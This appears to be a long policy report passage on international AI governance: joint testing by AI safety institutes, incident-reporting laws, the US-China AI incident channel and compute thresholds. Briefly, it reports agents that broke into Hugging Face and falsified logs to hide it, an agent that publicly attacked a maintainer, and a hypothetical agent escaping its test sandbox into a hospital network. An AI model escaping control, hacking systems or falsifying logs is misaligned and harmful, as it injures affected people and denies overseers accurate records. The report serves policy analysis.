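In July 2025 the same nine participants published a third exercise, this time on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the problem areas. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European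 Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and a mix of downloadable and closed models. They were more interested in problems of method than in the models' scores.

Agents are harder to score than chatbots because the tester has to judge a whole series of actions. In the third exercise, agents had trouble with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, according to a follow-up by the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026). The institutes also note that automated and human graders may disagree because people have different opinions about a task and its context. For example, two laboratories could disagree about whether an agent's email leaked sensitive data.

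Each exercise was technically harder than the one before. The first tested models on answering questions, the second on following safety rules in ten languages, and the third on acting with tools. The political demands on governments hardly grew. Members chose whether to join, mostly used material that was already public, and did not have to act on the results. No developer had to fix or withdraw a model because of the exercises. The United States helped lead the first exercise but does not appear among the participants in the other two.

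Governments have done more with closed models when working in pairs. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In 2025 they worked with both companies to find security flaws. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American centre, both companies described specific security improvements that came from this work. These tests seem to have led to more changes than the network's own exercises did, although the companies were free to ignore the findings.

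### What a joint test requires

Institutes that want to test a model together need access to it, a common set of tasks, a common way of scoring the answers, and rules for sharing what they find.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the most detailed agreement on these steps from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It came out in July 2026, when the network's members met in Seoul, and builds on a list of consensus areas they had published in February. It is non-binding guidance for independent evaluators.

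Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. For a closed model, testers need an account or special access, and for an unreleased one they need the developer's cooperation. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. The network has no rule that entitles members to such access or cooperation.

**Tasks.** Under the guidance, testers first decide why they are running the test. They then define exactly what they want to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, and choose tasks that measure it. They should avoid tasks on which all the best models already score highly, and check whether a model may have seen the questions in training. Keeping questions private reduces that risk, which is why Scale AI withheld the data for its chemistry test. However, ten governments cannot use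 a common test if one of them keeps it secret from the others.

The guidance requires testers to score every model in a comparison using the same criteria and the same graders. When a computer does the grading, testers should check a sample of its scores against human judgements. But testers may need a different prompt for each model if the aim is to find out the most it can do, because a badly chosen prompt can hide an ability. Two institutes could therefore both follow the guidance and still get different scores. They are supposed to document each change to their procedure so that others can see where a difference might come from.

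The network says that how much evaluators should share about their tests is an open question. Canada's institute, one of its members, has proposed that they be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous material, such as data on biological weapons or details of successful jailbreaks.

| Step | Has the network agreed on it? | Does it need the company's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access to the model | No | Not for open-weight models; usually for closed and unreleased ones |
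| Choosing tasks | Yes, for automated tests | No |
| Getting the model to do its best | Mostly | Sometimes, for instance to switch off safeguards |
| Scoring the answers | Yes, for automated tests | No |
| Sharing the results | Only in part | Depends on the terms of access |
| Acting on the results | No | Yes, unless a law requires action |

The guidance covers a fairly narrow set of tests. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. These last studies are especially relevant to severe risks, because several companies define their biological weapons thresholds by how much a model would help a novice or an expert.

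The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results. Ten governments could agree that a model answered 70 percent of a set of virology questions correctly and still disagree about whether that makes it too dangerous to release. The ministers at Seoul had hoped their proposals on thresholds would settle some of this. The network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents, which should close one of the gaps.

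### Powers and budgets

Most institutes can only advise. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied was set up without the power to act on its findings. The British institute, which was not in their sample, is a research organisation inside a ministry and relies on developers to cooperate.

The main exception is the EU's AI Office. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, demand access to it, and fine a developer that refuses. The network has no such powers and cannot use the EU's.

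American testing is voluntary too. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government access to frontier models 30 days before release. His administration had considered mandatory checks but dropped them, according to CEPA. In August it completed a separate voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not published the text a month later. Other governments can hardly align their tests with the framework until it is published.

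CAISSI receives $10 million a year. According to ABC News, that is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would therefore be roughly $80 million. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, thus spends far less on its testing centre than Britain does. American capacity is somewhat greater than CAISSI's budget suggests, because other agencies also work on the subject. For example, a security centre at the National Security Agency helped CAISSI write guidance on AI incidents. Canada's institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million for five years, or about C$10 million a year.

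### China and others outside the network

Neither China nor India is a member, although India hosted the 2026 summit. China's absence may be partly because the network grew out of a text that China did not sign in Seoul. Without China, the nine member countries and the Commission can compare methods with each other but not with the only other country that builds many frontier models.

Some Chinese experts want more joint testing. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* recommended that countries coordinate their safety evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence. It also called for tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and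 contributors included Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent.

The report explicitly does not represent any country's position. It shows that some Chinese researchers and companies support the idea, but not whether the Chinese government would let a foreign institute test an unreleased Chinese model. The US-China plan to exchange testing practices is between the two governments, outside the network.

### Did technical cooperation survive the political stalemate?

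The year after the Paris summit gives some support to the common hope that experts can keep working together when their governments cannot agree. The United States and the UK refused to sign the Paris statement, but both stayed in the network. The UK co-led the second exercise, published as the summit opened, and the third, published five months later. In early 2026 the American standards agency, NIST, published the members' shared list of testing practices under the network's new name (*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*).

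But Paris was an easy test of this cooperation because the statement contained nothing on evaluations. Refusing to sign it therefore gave neither government a reason to stop testing. The institutes also worked mostly on published models and general methods, so their governments gave up little by sharing them.

The 2026 dispute over access to the newest American models was a harder test. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign staff at American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. The department lifted it within three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). No one has reported that membership of the network exempted foreign testers from the ban.

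In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without first giving the British institute access, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relayed a Financial Times report, called it the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had not yet explained its decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later attributed the decision to a request from Washington that developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, withhold new models from the British institute. The institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release that month.

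The administration withdrew its request in October, after lobbying by the British AI minister. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could again give the institute early access. Neither the White House nor the companies had confirmed this.

During the same months, the network still met in Seoul and published its guidance. Technical cooperation continued as long as it concerned methods and models that were already available. Access to unreleased models was much less secure, even between two close allies that had tested models together for years. The October decision allows American developers to share their models with Britain but does not require them to.

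## How has international reporting on AI risks and incidents developed?

Governments that cannot test a foreign model themselves depend on what others report about it. These reports describe either how a company looks for risks in general or a particular incident. Companies have had an international questionnaire for describing their general approach since 2025. For incidents, there are some national laws, a common reporting form and, since September 2026, a promised channel between the United States and China. No AI agreement yet sets out when one government must warn another.

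### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 through its Hiroshima Process. One of the code's eleven actions is to work towards sharing and reporting information about incidents. The code does not define an incident, set a deadline or name a particular recipient for reports.

In February 2025 the OECD opened a voluntary questionnaire through which companies report on how they apply the code. It has seven parts:

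- finding and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- publishing information about models
- internal governance, including the handling of incidents
- marking AI-generated content
- research on safety
- contributions to wider public goals

Most of the questions are about procedures. A company describes how it records and shares information about incidents but does not have to list any, so a developer with a dozen serious incidents could give the same answer as one with none.

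Twenty organisations answered in the first cycle in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. The OECD's review that September found that larger technology firms generally used more advanced and varied methods to evaluate risk. Tools for marking AI-generated content were still uncommon outside a few large firms. The organisations wrote their own answers, which the OECD does not audit.

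The questionnaire is less demanding than the Seoul commitments, but every company answers the same questions. This makes the answers easier to compare than the safety frameworks that followed Seoul.

### A common definition and a common form

Governments need to agree on what counts as an incident before they can pool their reports. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) report in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the OECD found laws and databases differed on whether near misses count and whether someone must have been harmed.

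In 2024, the OECD defined an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities and the environment. The OECD calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly lead to such harm but has not.

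The OECD followed this in February 2025 with a common framework for incident reports. It has 29 fields, including what happened, how severe the harm was, who suffered it, and which model and data were involved. Only a few are compulsory. Countries don't have to use the framework, and those that do can adapt it to their own laws. It would become more useful if several governments collected reports under their own laws and stored them in the same fields.

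### Who must report at home

The EU has the most detailed reporting duties. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to fifteen days. The Act also has a separate reporting duty for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices, which takes effect when the rules on those systems start to apply.

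In the United States, the duty to report AI incidents comes from state law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers less time to report than California's Senate Bill 53 does. No federal law requires AI developers in general to report incidents, and federal guidance on responding to them is voluntary.

China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require much faster reporting, but they apply to whoever operates the affected network and are not specific to AI.

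| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Code of Practice | Developers of the largest general-purpose models that sign it | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure; 5 for serious security breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| EU: high-risk systems | Providers | Serious incidents | Authority of the country where it happened | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure |
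| California: SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York: RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | State government | 72 hours |
| China: cybersecurity rules | Network operators | Larger cybersecurity incidents | Cyberspace, sector or police authorities | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others |
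| US federal law | No general duty on AI developers | – | – | – |

The Western laws mostly require a model's developer to report incidents, whereas the Chinese rules require the victim to report them. A Chinese hospital might have to report a break-in within hours without knowing that an AI agent was responsible. The agent's American developer might know what happened but have two weeks to report it, or have no duty to report it at all.

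### When an incident is serious enough

The laws can also miss serious events because of how they define such events. Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and tried them on ten documented cases. They sorted the cases into three categories: five were "escalate", meaning countries need to coordinate, two were "alert", meaning countries should share information or offer support, and three were "discard".

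Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with existing law and found that both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 usually require reporting only after harm has happened. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts only if it leads to physical harm or damage. This is a problem when a developer can see a dangerous event but not its consequences. A company may notice that its model helped someone with a biological weapon and never learn what the person did next. The EU's Code of Practice partly fixes this, because its five-day deadline for reporting security breaches covers stolen weights.

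Other fields have solved the problem with short lists of events that governments must always report. Under the World Health Organization's rules, governments must report even a single case of smallpox. A 1986 treaty covers early notification of nuclear accidents. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar three-item list for AI: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a system.

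A high threshold can also exclude harm that is moderate or spread out. California sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A breach that affected 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm would fall below both figures. The laws also assess incidents one at a time. When users of xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, each image might have looked like a minor incident. By contrast, EU rules require banks and other financial firms to count failures with the same root cause together.

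Some harms have no clear beginning or end. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An emergency channel is of little use for such harms because it would be triggered constantly or never used. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring their usual rate and reporting abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud. Companies would first have to agree on categories.

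Ten cases are a small sample, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have classified them differently. Their criticism of the "confirmed harm" requirement doesn't depend on the sample, though, because it follows from the wording of the laws.

### The first US-China dialogue, 2023 to 2024

The United States and China had tried an AI dialogue before. In San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start one, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University.

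The two delegations seem to have had different aims. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Chinese side as treating the talks largely as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in writing and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China had never said this before (KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024)).

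The Geneva channel ended with the change of US president two months later. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* notes that the State Department post held by an official who had helped lead the talks also disappeared. Someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue recalled that the team was "far more laissez-faire" and did not seem interested.

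### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Fear of Anthropic's Mythos model helped change the Trump administration's mind. American and Chinese officials quietly explored an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 because the model had alarmed both governments, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In a statement carried by Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, but he did not mention a channel for incidents.

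US Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents when he met Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The US left chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Within a day, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to open an "incident line", according to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026).

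China and the US put their AI channel in writing on 25 and 26 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. Each government's text mentions the channel in one sentence, next to the agreement to hold a dialogue. The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). It is unclear from either AI text whether they would use the AI channel or the military one after an accident with a military AI system.

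The two governments described their agreement on the name differently. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference is harmless in itself, since both sides know which technology they mean, but it shows how an official account of a meeting can present one side's preference as a joint decision.

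It is also unclear how many times the dialogue has met. China's Commerce Ministry counted an exchange at that month's trade talks in the United States, apparently the New York meeting, as the "first dialogue" (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). That would explain why both written texts promised a "next" exchange in November. But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported, citing the American administration, that the November talks would be the first. Neither count includes the Geneva talks.

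It was also unclear how much the leaders wanted from the talks. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Xi spoke instead about keeping AI under human control. Bessent was more specific about possible topics, mentioning autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

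A Tsinghua University researcher quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina had argued for narrow subjects of this kind because a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic. According to the US state broadcaster VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

### Shenzhen: what is in writing and what is not

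Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more on AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout does not mention the incident channel or military AI. The American government had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared.

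Bessent and Trump made the larger claims, about military decisions and "joint guardrails", in spoken remarks the next day. According to Frudd (2026, *Bessent*), Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. None of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

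| Date | Commitment | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written statements by both governments |
| May 2026 | A dialogue between the two governments on AI | Chinese foreign ministry briefing |
| Sept 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits; a channel for incidents | Written statements by both governments |
| Nov 2026 | More communication on AI safety risks | Chinese readout, as a call by Xi |
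| Nov 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, on television |
| Nov 2026 | "Joint guardrails"; "reasonable regulations" | Trump, to reporters |

A spoken agreement between two presidents can still matter, and Xi's line that "AI always remains under human control" is at least compatible with Bessent's account. But Xi had already used that phrase in Washington about AI in general, and it does not commit the Chinese army to anything specific.

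The Lima statement was narrower than what Bessent described, because it covered only nuclear weapons. It was also much firmer, because both governments published it and it is clear what counts as a decision to use a nuclear weapon. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that after Shenzhen the two governments would still have to decide which operations count as "major" and how much a human must do to be "involved".

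### Did the November dialogue take place?

No English-language report confirms that the AI dialogue met separately in November. Bessent had said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue (HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)), and the presidents did discuss AI there. Neither side has described any exchange of testing methods, and most people would not call a few minutes of conversation between two presidents a dialogue on risks, though the governments could claim that it kept their promise of an "exchange".

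The Board of Trade, which the two countries set up in the same months, has a much clearer record. Trump and Xi agreed on it in May. It began operating in late September and held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Its farm group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss product rules and market access (Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026)). So the two governments can arrange working meetings quickly when they want to. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, thought farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips.

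The incident channel had no public rules two days before the Shenzhen meeting. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The readout from Shenzhen did not include these details either. The two governments may have agreed on triggers and contacts in private, but companies and hospitals still don't know what they are expected to report.

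It is unclear which offices would be involved. China's foreign ministry led its delegation in Geneva, but in 2026 the Commerce Ministry reported on AI talks held under the trade mechanism, while the foreign ministry spoke of an "intergovernmental dialogue". On the American side, the Treasury has done most of the public work, though a finance ministry is an odd place to receive an urgent warning about a runaway agent. The arrangement could also end when the officials who run it leave, as the Geneva channel did.

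### An AI agent in a foreign hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an autonomous agent's hacking skills when the agent escapes its test environment and enters the network of a hospital in China. It copies some patient records and shuts down the appointment system for six hours, but nobody is injured. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA a similar example, saying he expects the channel to focus on incidents such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Such an incident is plausible, since agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

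The hospital first notices that a server is down and that someone has logged in from abroad. If the disruption is large enough, it must report to the Chinese authorities within hours, but it can only report a cyberattack from an American address. The company has the information that would show it was an accident, but it has to look for it. In the Hugging Face case, the agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

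Once the company discovers the incident, it may have no duty to report it. California's law requires a report on loss of control only if it causes a death or injury, and the damage in this case is far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The company's lawyers could dispute whether these conditions are met, and they would have up to 15 days to do so. If the company decided to report, it would report to California's emergency office, which may pass the report to the federal government but does not have to.

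Now suppose that Washington does hear about it, and uses the criteria of Gomez and colleagues to decide whether to call Beijing.

| Criterion | The hospital case |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause it? | Yes, according to the company's logs; the hospital cannot tell |
| 2. Is this kind of incident excluded, for instance as military? | No |
| 3. Is it on the list for immediate escalation? | Yes, if this counts as loss of the developer's control |
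| 4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? | Probably, with other escapes from tests |
| 5. What harm occurred, and was it severe? | Lost service and privacy; probably not severe |
| 6. Does containing it require other countries? | Yes: the agent runs in one country and the hospital is in another |
| 7. Is there permanent damage that affects other countries? | The hospital cannot take back copied records, but effects elsewhere are doubtful |
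| 8. Was it a near miss that exposes a wider weakness? | Yes |

The third criterion decides the result. If the agent had escaped its developer's control, the result is "escalate", whatever the harm. If the company could have stopped it at any moment but wasn't watching, the result is probably "alert". Reasonable people could disagree about this. In one of the ten original cases, an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Gomez and colleagues classed the case as an "alert", although they listed it under loss of control.

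Either result would justify a call to Beijing under these criteria. No public rule under the US-China agreement requires one, and Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear what kind of notification each side would give. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because investigators can rarely establish it at the start and because health authorities must report a disease outbreak whether or not somebody caused it on purpose. In this case, however, intent would be the most important question for the Chinese government, and an American official's assurance that the incident was an accident would not settle it, because an official would say the same after a deliberate attack.

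The best evidence would be the company's logs, but those might reveal how the agent works and which weaknesses it used. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A partial solution would be to share just enough detail, such as login times and the addresses the agent used, for the hospital to shut the agent out and check the claim against its own records.

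The reporting chain would be no more reliable if the countries were reversed. China's cybersecurity rules require operators to report incidents on their own networks, but it is much less clear that a Chinese developer would have to report what its agent did on the network of a hospital in Ohio.

Triolo seems right that each government first needs a domestic law requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments then need a common threshold for notifying each other. The second step could start sooner on a small scale. Washington and Beijing could name two offices to take calls and agree on a short list of events that always justify one. But an American official can only make that call if a company has told the government what its AI agent did.

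## Why is there no agreed international compute threshold?

A compute threshold could alert governments before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests can begin only once there is a model to test, and incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. No international agreement contains a compute threshold, although the EU and California have set thresholds in their own laws and researchers have drafted several treaties based on compute thresholds.

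### Why lawmakers count training compute

A developer can estimate the computation for a training run in advance from the number of chips and the length of the run, but nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three further advantages of regulating compute rather than data or algorithms: outsiders can detect large training runs, which need buildings and a great deal of electricity; governments can deny people access to advanced chips; and operations can be counted, which makes them a usable proxy for capability.

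The supply chain also helps, because it depends on a few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms produce the special memory the chips need.

Crossing a threshold can require a developer to notify a government, evaluate the model and reduce its risks, obtain a licence, or stop. The stricter the requirement, the more damage a badly chosen threshold does. If a notification threshold is too low, companies fill in some unnecessary forms. If a prohibition starts too low, companies lose useful products, and if it starts too high, it permits models it was meant to prevent.

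### The figures in law

| Law | Figure | What it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California: SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Incident reports; published safety frameworks from large developers | In force |
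| New York: RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations in the bill passed in 2025 | Incident reports from large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU threshold is somewhat flexible. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can place a smaller model in the same category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

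The tenfold gap between the European and American figures is small relative to how fast training compute grows. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs would go from the EU's figure to California's in about 20 months.

The same growth is bringing more models into the EU's category. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to a change. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note had apparently listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. The consolidated text of 27 July still used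 10²⁵.

These laws also rely on companies' own reports. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the US had set up an independent technical way to check a developer's compute figure or detect unreported training runs.

### The figures in treaty proposals

The treaty proposals come from researchers and advocacy groups, most of whom believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at one such group, the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals and found that four specified a threshold. The four are by Al Ramiah and colleagues; Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues; and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, whose proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). An older draft by Miotti, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also gives figures.

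| Proposal | Prohibition above | Regulation, monitoring or licensing above |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The highest prohibition starts at a thousand times more compute than the lowest, partly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, respond with a low threshold because they think one that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. They also expect algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect, which would make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable than it would be today.

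The proposed treaty's compute threshold is lower than the training compute of models that were already public when it was written. The proposal estimates that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The treaty would let people keep using both models but would ban training new ones on that scale.

The 10²⁷ proposals would let developers train models under licence in a wide band from 10²⁵ upwards. This seems to assume that a regulator could tell which models in the band are safe. Scher and colleagues reject that assumption, arguing that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make very advanced AI reliably follow human values.

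A treaty's purpose seems to matter as much as the technical evidence when setting a compute threshold. Between 2023 and 2025, the threshold for Miotti's proposed ban rose from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, although better algorithms would have been a reason to lower it. The more likely explanation is that the later plan adds its ban to a licensing system, whereas the earlier one was meant to stop development close to where it stood.

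Even an agreed threshold would need a definition of what to count. Miotti's 2023 draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do much of their training with shorter, less precise numbers. Read literally, the draft would not count most of those operations.

### How quickly a fixed number ages

Algorithms keep getting more efficient, so developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency improves *g* times a year, a capability that needs *C* FLOP today will need *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years. For a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, the results are:

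| Improvement per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

At the slowest of these rates, it would take just over two years for the compute needed to train an equivalent of today's 10²⁵ FLOP model to fall below a ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. At six times a year, it would take 15 months.

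*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports published estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Scher and colleagues use the lowest figure. After three years, even a factor of 6, near the low end of the range, would leave the compute needed at an eighth of what it would be with a factor of 3. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That is about two years of average progress at once, and negotiators could not have planned for it.

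A regulator who wants to supervise only the largest models has to raise the threshold as training runs grow. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, with periodic reviews. Miotti's draft treaty says that thresholds will have to come down. Both are sensible for their own purposes. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that doubles every six months reaches 6.4 × 10²⁶ after three years, while one that follows a threefold yearly gain in efficiency falls to 3.7 × 10²³. The first is then more than 1,700 times the second. Governments would have to agree on what the threshold is for before they could agree on whether to raise or lower it.

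The EU can change its threshold without a new treaty. The AI Act tells the Commission to amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. If even a single authority with a clear mandate is slow to act, a group of rival states will probably be slower. Miotti's draft provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year, and for an agency that could eventually adjust the thresholds. Without such an agency, states would have to agree again each time a threshold was lowered, and each reduction would bring more companies and smaller data centres under the rules.

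Smaller clusters would also need monitoring. Scher and colleagues would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If that limit had to fall threefold each year to give the same assurance, it would be below two chips after two years and below one after three.

Scher and colleagues, like Barnett, therefore want to stop compute thresholds going out of date so quickly by restricting research into more capable general AI. Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, though they accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The restrictions would also make the treaty much more demanding, since governments would have to limit what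 scientists may study as well as large computers.

### Compute that the count misses

Developers increasingly make models more capable after the main training run. They can train a model further on particular tasks, or let it work longer on each question. "Reasoning" models rely on the second method, producing long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

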